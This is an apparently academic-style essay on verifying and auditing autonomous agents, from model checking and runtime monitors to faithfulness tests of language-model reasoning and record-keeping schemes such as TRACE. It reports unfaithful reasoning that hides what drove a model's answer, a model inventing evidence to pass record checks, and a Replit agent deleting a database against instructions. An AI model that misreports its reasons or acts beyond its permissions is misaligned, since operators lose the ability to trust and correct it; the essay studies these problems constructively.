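Published case studies are mostly small. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a comparison of AJPF with the model checkers SPIN and PRISM used simple cases, the largest with 408 states. PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check a probabilistic model with 98 states. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) reports that the checker MCMAS took 0.632 seconds to check properties about how an unmanned boat deals with lost communication, collision risks, malfunctions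 and limited energy. The paper cites this short time as a sign that MCMAS can handle more complex scenarios, but one fast run is weak evidence because the number of states can grow very quickly.

For example, suppose S1 has ten beliefs that can each be true or false, a countdown from 15 to 0, and a position from 0 to 20 in its movement plan. This gives up to 2¹⁰ × 16 × 21 = 344,064 states, although S1 may never reach many of them. A countdown for a second question raises the maximum to about 5.5 million.

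Researchers have also checked whether agents choose permissible actions. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) presents a prototype that models obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and answers temporal-logic queries about an agent's decisions. The experiments tested whether the computation is feasible.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) consider a "governor" that assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. An earlier design put this function inside the agent, where it affects the choice of plans.

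### An aircraft without brakes

That design comes from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, in which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen to create Ethan, a language for unmanned aircraft. An Ethan agent has a ranked list of ethical concerns. If it has no plan for a situation, or its plans fail, it requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each plan with the concerns it may violate, and the agent picks the plan whose violations are least serious.

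In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The concerns have ranks from 1, the least serious to violate, to 4, the most serious:

| Plan | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), damage to runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with the manned aircraft (4) |

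The agent turns left because the most serious violation on that side has rank 2. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a formal verification that such an agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

If the planner failed to account for the person on the right, the agent would choose from incorrectly labelled plans and still satisfy the property. The prototype used planners hard-coded for each scenario. Ethan also relies on the agent's ordinary plans being ethical, so the ranking does not protect against a harmful ordinary plan, such as S1's detour.

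The ranking itself can also be wrong. The code printed for the brake scenario numbers the concerns in the opposite order, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for a collision with the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with these numbers should drive straight towards the manned aircraft. The reversed order is probably a slip in the printed code, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But a proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either order, so someone has to check the ranking separately.

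A proof about the agent's decisions also does not cover its motors, sensors or radio. Fisher notes in the slides of a talk that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. For example, S1 might decide to reply to the operator and believe it has done so when its transmitter is broken. A property about S1's beliefs would then hold even though the operator had received no reply.

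### Dialogues that a program can run

The fourth property, that every inquiry ends, depends on both parties' moves. In *Executable Logic for Dialogical Argumentation* (2012), Black and Hunter proposed writing dialogue systems as rules that a computer can execute. A dialogue state has a public part that both agents see and a private part for each agent. If a rule's condition is true, the agent may add or delete statements, and a selection function chooses among the applicable rules.

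Even a very simple system can run forever. In one example, Ann believes p and Bob believes ¬p. Each has a rule to claim what they believe and pass the turn to the other, so they keep repeating their claims.

Black and Hunter prove that if each rule has only finitely many instances, then for any starting state there is a finite state machine that accepts exactly the dialogues that end. A finite state machine is a diagram of states and the steps between them. Designers can analyse it with existing tools to check whether a dialogue can end, whether it must end, and which states it can reach. For Ann and Bob, the diagram contains two states that lead only to each other. Black and Hunter leave a fuller treatment of infinite dialogues to future work.

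Such an analysis would find a fault in the seven-move protocol for inquiries. The operator may close the inquiry only when no obligation is open except overdue ones, but only *ask* sets a deadline. A run can therefore go as follows:

1. The operator asks why S1 took the detour.
2. S1 replies that C3 was on the direct route.
3. The operator uses *why* to demand reasons for this statement.
4. S1 never responds.

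S1's obligation stays open but never becomes overdue, so the operator can never close the inquiry and give a judgment. Adding deadlines to *why* and *challenge* as well would solve this.

A dialogue can also end without settling anything. In Black and Hunter's main example, Paul claims that a car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that airbags can explode and that the car is too fast. Paul dismisses the reports of exploding airbags as unreliable journalism, and the dialogue stops, although nobody has answered the objection about speed and Paul has not withdrawn his claim. The designer of an inquiry should therefore also check that no objection is left unanswered when the inquiry closes.

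Black and Hunter also define when an agent complies with a protocol. Roughly, each of the agent's rules must be at least as restrictive as some rule of the protocol. This prevents illegal moves, but an agent with no rules also complies, because it never says anything. The designer therefore has to check separately that S1 replies in time.

The finite state machine describes dialogues from one starting state, which includes both agents' beliefs. The designer has to repeat the analysis for different beliefs, and can hardly list everything a human operator might think.

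### Testing the norms with a theorem prover

The norms themselves may contradict each other or have unintended consequences. LogiKEy is a framework for testing them. Pardo and colleagues describe it as having three layers: one or more logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories in the middle, and concrete applications at the top. LogiKEy translates all three into higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose logic, so that existing programs such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III can search for proofs and counterexamples.

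S1's duty to report missed deadlines shows how the layers work together. A designer could put standard deontic logic in the bottom layer, S1's three norms about replying and reporting in the middle, and the fact that S1 did not reply on time at the top. A theorem prover should find the contradiction from Chisholm's puzzle. The designer could then replace that logic with one that handles duties arising from a violation, adapt the norms if necessary, and run the test again.

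According to Pardo and colleagues, representing a deontic logic in this way is not straightforward, but small changes are much easier afterwards. They hope this will let people without specialist training design normative theories.

If the prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the designer has learned little, because no program can settle every question in higher-order logic. Norms can also be consistent but bad. For example, a one-day threshold for maps contradicts none of S1's other norms. A proof about the norms also doesn't show that S1's program follows them, so the designer would still need to verify the program.

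### Watching the agent at work

A runtime monitor checks a property while the agent is operating. To check the deadline, it would start a timer at each question in scope and stop it when S1 replies. Suppose the operator asks a question at 14:00. If S1 has not replied, the monitor could warn it at 14:10 and report a violation at 14:15. The warning is useful because S1 can still reply in time.

The monitor examines only the run that takes place, so it does not have to check millions of possible states. For the same reason, it cannot show that S1 will meet its next deadline. If the protocol requires an inquiry to end but sets no time limit, the monitor can never report a violation of that requirement, because the inquiry might still end later.

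Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof. If the designer assumed that movement plans take at most 20 minutes, but a landslide makes one take 40, the monitor can report that the proof no longer applies. The accountability agreements of Baldoni and colleagues could then be used to pass this report to the agent in charge of recovery.

If the monitor reads only S1's own log, it will miss any question that S1 failed to record. A monitor on the radio network would see the question and could check whether a reply arrived in time. To check whether the reply was valid, it would also need S1's trace, and any gaps in the trace would limit that check.

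### Questioning a system that cannot explain itself

Some agents contain parts that learned their behaviour from data and have no readable rules. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes examining such systems through a dialogue between an "investigator" agent and a "suspect" agent. The suspect is a program wrapped around the learning system. It runs the system on chosen inputs and describes the outputs in the terms of a policy.

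Their example is a film recommender that suggests ten films to a user who likes a given film. The policy has one norm. If the film is an independently produced action film with a female director, the recommendations must cover at least ten genres. The procedure has four steps:

1. The investigator derives topics from the norm. There are seven of them: films by women, independent films, action films, and the combinations of these categories.
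2. For each film within a topic, the suspect states whether the variety of the recommendations is high, medium or low. Each statement is an argument that consists of an input and a description.
3. Two arguments attack each other if their inputs are similar but their descriptions differ. Here, inputs are similar if the user is the same and the films have similar keywords.
4. The investigator computes the extensions and accepts a topic *sceptically* if its descriptions appear in every extension, or *credulously* if each appears in at least one.

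For films by women, the suspect put forward ten arguments. The grounded extension contained three of them, including one for high variety. There were also four stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. Another argument for high variety appeared in only one of these, so Aler Tubella and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence for it.

However, the published attacks do not quite fit the definition. Four of the ten arguments all attack each other, which would require four different descriptions, and there are only three. The example therefore illustrates the method but is not reliable evidence about the recommender.

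Unlike a statistical test, the method treats one exception the same as many when it assesses consistency. Suppose S1 had a learned route planner, and an investigator tested it in 100 similar situations where C3 needed the road. The planner gives way 99 times and blocks C3 once. The argument from the exception attacks the other 99, and each of them attacks it. The grounded extension is empty, and there are two stable extensions, one with the 99 arguments and one with the exception. "Gives way" is therefore credulously but not sceptically acceptable. The result would be the same if the planner gave way 50 times and blocked C3 50 times.

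It may be right for a single exception to a rule about rescue to prevent acceptance, but an operator would also want to know how often the planner fails. Aler Tubella and colleagues say their approach complements statistical methods.

The test for accepting a topic has a more serious problem. In the film example, each topic includes all three descriptions, and a topic is accepted only if all of its descriptions occur. A recommender that always produced high variety would never yield "medium" or "low", so the investigator would reject every topic even though the recommender complied. Limiting the topic to "high" does not help, because the suspect may then put forward only arguments for high variety, and a single one is enough for acceptance. A better test would let the suspect use all three descriptions but require an accepted argument for high variety for every film that the norm covers.

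The example's specification also contains a small mistake. The norm requires at least ten genres, but the suspect describes variety as high only if there are more than ten. A list with exactly ten genres would therefore meet the norm but count as medium variety. Mistakes like this are easy to make when translating a policy into code, and a readable dialogue at least gives people a chance to notice them.

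Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work if the investigator cannot construct suitable inputs or describe the outputs in the policy's terms. The method also examines only behaviour, so an investigator could discover that S1's route planner blocks C3 in certain situations, but not why. It therefore cannot replace a trace when the operator asks for reasons.

### Is the specification right?

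Validation needs human judgment, so the people doing it must first understand the specification. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formal properties into natural language so that stakeholders can compare them with the requirements. For example, the designer could show rescue workers "S1 never requests a mapping flight if its map is less than a day old". A worker with earthquake experience might object that a day is far too long.

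Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that an ethical reasoning system is correct, partly because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They distinguish two broad categories of ethical property that arose in their work, and call on other researchers to approach the question more systematically. Designers can verify that S1 follows a priority between rescue and supplies, but they do not yet have a standard method for showing that the priority is right.

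Another approach is to observe what a specification leads to. Cranefield and Oren propose a testbed that simulates a complex task such as the earthquake relief operation. At first, it would test individual skills while the designers script everything else:

- determining whether an account soundly explains the observed behaviour
- recognising from an account that the other party has a different model of the domain, and working out the differences
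- predicting the effects of sanctions and remedies, and selecting among them
- deciding when to start an inquiry

A simulator is particularly useful for the first skill because it contains a complete record of what happened. If S1 claimed that C3 had blocked the road, the testers could check C3's position without relying on anyone's log.

Later, the testbed would run the whole accountability process in a fixed organisation over time. At first, the environment would be fairly predictable, and the agents' plans and norms would be good enough for their tasks. The designers would then make the environment more complex, require more coordination, and occasionally change the organisation's goals, values and norms. The agents would have to use accountability to improve, or at least maintain, the system's performance.

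To test whether any benefit comes from accountability, researchers would also have to run the same organisation without inquiries. They should count the time and resources inquiries use, and continue each trial long enough for delayed harm to appear. A trial that ended one day after the operator postponed the drones' maintenance would have recorded only the benefit of more frequent mapping.

Cranefield and Oren's testbed is a proposal, and good results in it would not guarantee good results in a real emergency. Aler Tubella and colleagues observe that simulators and tests can cover only what their developers thought of. If the developers left out the effect of cold weather on batteries, for example, no simulated drone would crash because of it, and no inquiry would reveal that the battery check was wrong.

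## When the agent is a language model

S1 has so far been a program with explicit plans and rules. The code that checked the age of its map could also write the result to the trace, so the decision and the record came from the same test. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights learned from large amounts of text. If S1 ran on a language model, its prompt could contain the rule about mapping flights, but S1 could drive off without any separate step applying that rule.

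The designer could still log the prompt, the sensor readings, the commands to the motors and any reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The reasoning text needs more caution than the other entries because it is itself an output of the model. S1 might write that its map is too recent for a mapping flight, but take the detour because an earlier message mentioned one. Cranefield and colleagues test a reply against the reasoning the agent actually used, but nobody has a language model's actual reasoning in readable form. S1's reply may agree with its earlier reasoning text even though both are wrong about why it took the detour.

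### Did the stated reasons cause the action?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes this definition in an instruction to models, along with two common failures: an explanation may contain something that was not part of the model's reasoning, or it may leave out something that was causally important.

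Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning text never mentions it, the text has left out a cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. Other experiments alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into a decisive step, the model probably did not need that step.

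The results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* also reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the comparison used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice benchmark. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), two analyses from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, while later work found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If this carries over to robots, S1's text would be a better guide to how it planned a complicated route than to why it did not request a flight, a decision that takes only two comparisons.

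An operator could check a stated reason by changing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors the reasoning text called decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that text implies. As an illustration, suppose S1 claims that it did not request a flight because its map was two hours old. The operator runs the decision 20 times with the original map and 20 times with a map that is 30 hours old:

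| Result | Flights requested, 2-hour map | Flights requested, 30-hour map | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The age of the map mattered |
| Second possibility | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Something else probably decided the matter |

The test can expose a false reason, but it finds an omitted one only if the operator thinks of varying it. The test also requires S1 to record the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the sensor data and the settings that control randomness. A projection that keeps only the facts S1 cited would not be enough to repeat the decision, and if the supplier withdraws that version, the operator can no longer run the test.

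### Nine models defend their verdicts

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, set aside what caused a verdict and tested whether a model can defend it. They used 200 moral dilemmas from a benchmark called MoralChoice, all from the part where neither option is clearly preferable. With no correct answers to compare against, they scored the quality of the defence in four phases:

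1. The model gives its verdict. The protocol separates the reasoning before the verdict from the justification that accompanies it, and treats each as a text to be defended.
2. A judge model identifies the argumentation scheme in the text, which is a common pattern of argument such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. It then adapts the critical questions for that scheme to the dilemma.
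3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence.

The criteria come from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together provide adequate grounds for it. The judges applied these criteria to each answer and similar ones to the defence as a whole, marking each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met. Henselmans and colleagues counted a defence as failed if it did not meet at least one criterion.

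Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 scores, each from one judge for one defence. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, which removed 400 scores, and refusals and parsing errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people decided the other 352. Only 18.2 per cent of scores were failures, so two judges who flagged that share at random would already agree about 70 per cent of the time, which makes the actual agreement less impressive than it looks. Nobody reviewed the cases where the judges agreed, so any errors they shared would remain.

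| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Failed | Scheme changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Not measurable |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
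| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 42.0% |

Models almost never failed on relevance and rarely failed on acceptability. Most failures were due to inadequate grounds, either in a single answer or in the defence as a whole. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often (13.4 per thousand words, against 8.8). The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1 per cent of cells. More often, they weakened a claim when challenged on it.

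The judges scored the defence of the reasoning higher than the defence of the later justification. According to the paper's abstract, this held for every criterion, but in the detailed results the difference was not significant for the relevance of individual answers. The advantage is small, at most 0.041 points on the 0-to-1 scale for any one model. It may also be partly an artefact of the procedure, because a model defending its reasoning was given both the reasoning and the justification, while a model defending its justification was given only the justification. Henselmans and colleagues concede that they have not ruled this out, and suggest an experiment that gives the justification comparable support.

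The last column of the table shows how often a model's reasoning and justification used different schemes. Every model for which this could be measured changed scheme on at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. Value-based practical reasoning, which resembles the scheme of Atkinson and colleagues, fell from about 72 per cent of the reasoning texts to 67 per cent of the justifications, while appeals to consequences rose from about 8 to 16 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues suspect that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader.

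These net shifts are much smaller than the number of changes for individual dilemmas, so many changes cancelled each other out. Some changes could be classification errors, because a single judge model assigned all the schemes. Having it classify the same texts twice would show how many. The rise in appeals to consequences is harder to explain this way, since random errors would not so consistently produce more of them in the justifications.

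### Why a good defence may be unfaithful

None of this shows why the model reached its verdict. If S1 took the detour to spare its motors, it could still defend that choice with the argument about C3's rescue. Giving the real reason would be faithful but would justify the detour poorly, so a protocol that rewards defensible answers would score the invented justification higher. Training models on such scores could therefore make them better at inventing reasons.

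Henselmans and colleagues take their results as evidence against a strong form of the view that models merely imitate moral reasoning. If that form were true, the imitation should break down when the models are asked specific questions. The models did withstand questioning, but so would a system that can compose a new argument for each question, whatever produced its verdict. The protocol is more convincing as a way to filter out bad defences, because a defence that contradicts itself or relies on false premises is inadequate however the model arrived at it.

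Using models as judges also limits the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the critical questions, scored every defence and was one of the nine models under test. It does not seem to have favoured its own defences, since it had the highest failure rate and GPT-5.4 rated them about as harshly. The failure rate for Llama 3.3 is less reliable because the model often did not follow the required answer format, and the judges then scored the wrong text.

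Nobody outside OpenAI could read GPT-5.4's reasoning, and the judges saw summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that may misrepresent the original. For an account-taker, this limited access is a more serious obstacle than a low score. GPT-5.4 gave the best defences in the study, but an operator could not compare them with the reasoning behind the verdict.

The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and no affected person took part. In an inquiry, a party that faces a good objection should concede or retract. The scoring treats justified and evasive concessions alike, so it may penalise a model for conceding a good point. Henselmans and colleagues call for tests in which the model has a role and responsibilities, and the other party can accept or reject its concessions.

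### A record before every lasting change

If the reasons a model gives after acting are unreliable, a designer can require a record before the action. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records and one rule for using them: "no durable state change without a record". An agent may not store a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists.

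Each record contains a claim and its type, such as a prediction or a causal claim, because different types need different evidence. It also lists the premises, the evidence, the objections and the tests the claim failed. The verdict is to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim, and a deferral specifies the missing evidence. Nobody may alter a stored record, so corrections are made as linked revisions. The component that acts on a record must treat an incomplete record as a refusal and may refuse to act even if the verdict is favourable. It must also add its own decision to the record.

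Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue in which four residents are waiting for a boat:

1. A prediction model gives the short northern channel a 0.92 chance of success. However, other scores show that the situation is unlike those the model can reliably predict.
2. The record for the northern route defers the decision and asks for a current observation.
3. A second record approves a drone flight to inspect the channel.
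4. The drone finds debris, and a revision rejects the northern route.
5. Another record supports a longer southern route, and the boat can leave.

The rescue is an illustration with invented numbers. Chang and Chang leave it to future work to test whether TRACE improves an agent's decisions, but they state in advance what would count against the design. For example, the records have no practical value if an agent that uses them makes no fewer errors than an identical agent without them and repeats its errors just as often.

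If the system enforces the rule, TRACE also lets an account-taker find out why the system allowed an action, which is a different question from faithfulness. The boat cannot then leave without a suitable record, so the record is certainly part of the reason it left. It remains uncertain why the language model proposed the action, and the rule requires no record of options the model never proposed. If S1 never considered a mapping flight, TRACE would not help the operator learn why.

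The records can also be false. Chang and Chang acknowledge that the automatic checks compare a record's fields only with each other, so a model that invents evidence can pass them. Under TRACE, the Replit agent that deleted a database against explicit instructions would first have needed a record giving grounds for the deletion, but it could have claimed that the user had agreed. To catch a false claim like this, the component that controls the database would have to look up the user's instruction itself.

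### Letting a solver draw the conclusion

Another way to make a decision traceable is to have a deterministic solver compute it instead of the language model. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes systems in which a language model turns claims and evidence into arguments with numerical strengths, which the solver then uses to compute the decision. Anyone with the arguments and strengths can repeat the computation.

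Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, measured how such systems perform. Their solver starts with a base strength β for a claim and adjusts it according to the arguments. With one supporting argument of strength s, one attacking argument of strength a, and full weight for both, the final strength is

β + (1 − β)(s − a)  if s ≥ a,  and  β − β(a − s)  otherwise.

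The system accepts the claim if the result is at least 0.5. For example, suppose the claim "S1 should request a mapping flight" has s = 0.6 and a = 0.5. If β is 0.5, the final strength is 0.55 and the system accepts the claim. If β is 0.3, the final strength is 0.37 and the system rejects it. The arguments are the same in both cases, so an account that lists only the arguments would omit the value of β, which changed the decision.

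Han and colleagues compared methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as which side won. A language model alone answered 74.4 per cent correctly. ArgLLM, an existing system in which the model writes arguments for and against a claim, reached 65.7 per cent at best. Their own method, Qnt-Arg, bases the arguments on what each speaker said and reached 78.4 per cent. It takes β from a separate model that outputs a score for each answer. That model alone reached 77.0 per cent, and Qnt-Arg fell to 74.8 per cent when β was set to a neutral 0.5. Much of Qnt-Arg's advantage over the language model therefore came from the separate model's scores, which have no stated reasons. When the separate model was confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

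The second method, Qlt-Arg, checks factual claims against retrieved documents. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and a solver computes the grounded extension. One question was whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article had the higher credibility score and defeated the headline, and the language model changed its answer from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no".

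Such conflicts were rare. When the system retrieved ten passages per question, the solver accepted all of them in 73 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Using the solver's result only when it rejected a passage improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points over a model that simply read the documents. The language model still sees the rejected passages and gives the final answer, so it can disregard the solver. The grounded extension therefore shows which evidence the model had reason to trust, but not which evidence it used.

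*ARGORA* (2026) has several language-model experts build a graph of arguments, then changes single links to find out which ones influence the decision. This causal test applies to the graph, not to the models that wrote the arguments. The paper leaves the question of whether people benefit from these explanations to future research.

### Can the model replace the solver?

A designer might want the language model, instead of the solver, to work out which arguments stand. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, the system that represents norms as rules with exceptions. It evaluated 18 models, none from Anthropic or OpenAI's proprietary GPT series, and checked their answers with a symbolic program.

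The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent of all problems but only 57.5 per cent of those where it had to identify why a claim fails and which arguments defeat it. These problems are the closest to an operator's "why not" questions. The model scored 93.6 out of 100 on them when partly correct answers earned credit, so its diagnoses were usually almost right. In an inquiry, though, the part it missed could be the obstacle the operator needs to remove.

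Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model on problems of this kind. Its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent on tasks that require changing a set of rules and arguments to obtain a given result, but only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent on tasks that mostly require analysing them, such as finding out why a conclusion fails. A solver is safer for this analysis, provided that its input is correct.

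### Norms outside the model

Producing correct input is difficult when the norms are in ordinary language. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) present a system in which a language model translates a problem into a logic program that can represent exceptions, then revises the program when the solver returns structured feedback. This process can catch a program that does not run, but it may miss one that runs with the map threshold set at one hour instead of 24.

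The translation can also include a moral decision. In an example from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), there are reasons for and against giving a medical treatment. The deontic logic can represent both reasons but is not designed to resolve the conflict between them. The language model adds a statement that one reason takes precedence in the circumstances, and the logic then derives an obligation to give the treatment. The derivation is valid, so an account-taker who wants to dispute the treatment should question the precedence, which came from the model.

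People could instead write the norms and keep them separate from what the agent has learned. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) does this for a planner that uses a model of its environment, with robot laws written in defeasible deontic logic. The notation has an operator, ⊗, for obligations that compensate for a violation. S1's duties could take the form "reply by the deadline ⊗ report the missed deadline". If S1 ran on a language model, a separate program could apply this rule to the message log and require the report, without relying on the model's explanation for not replying.
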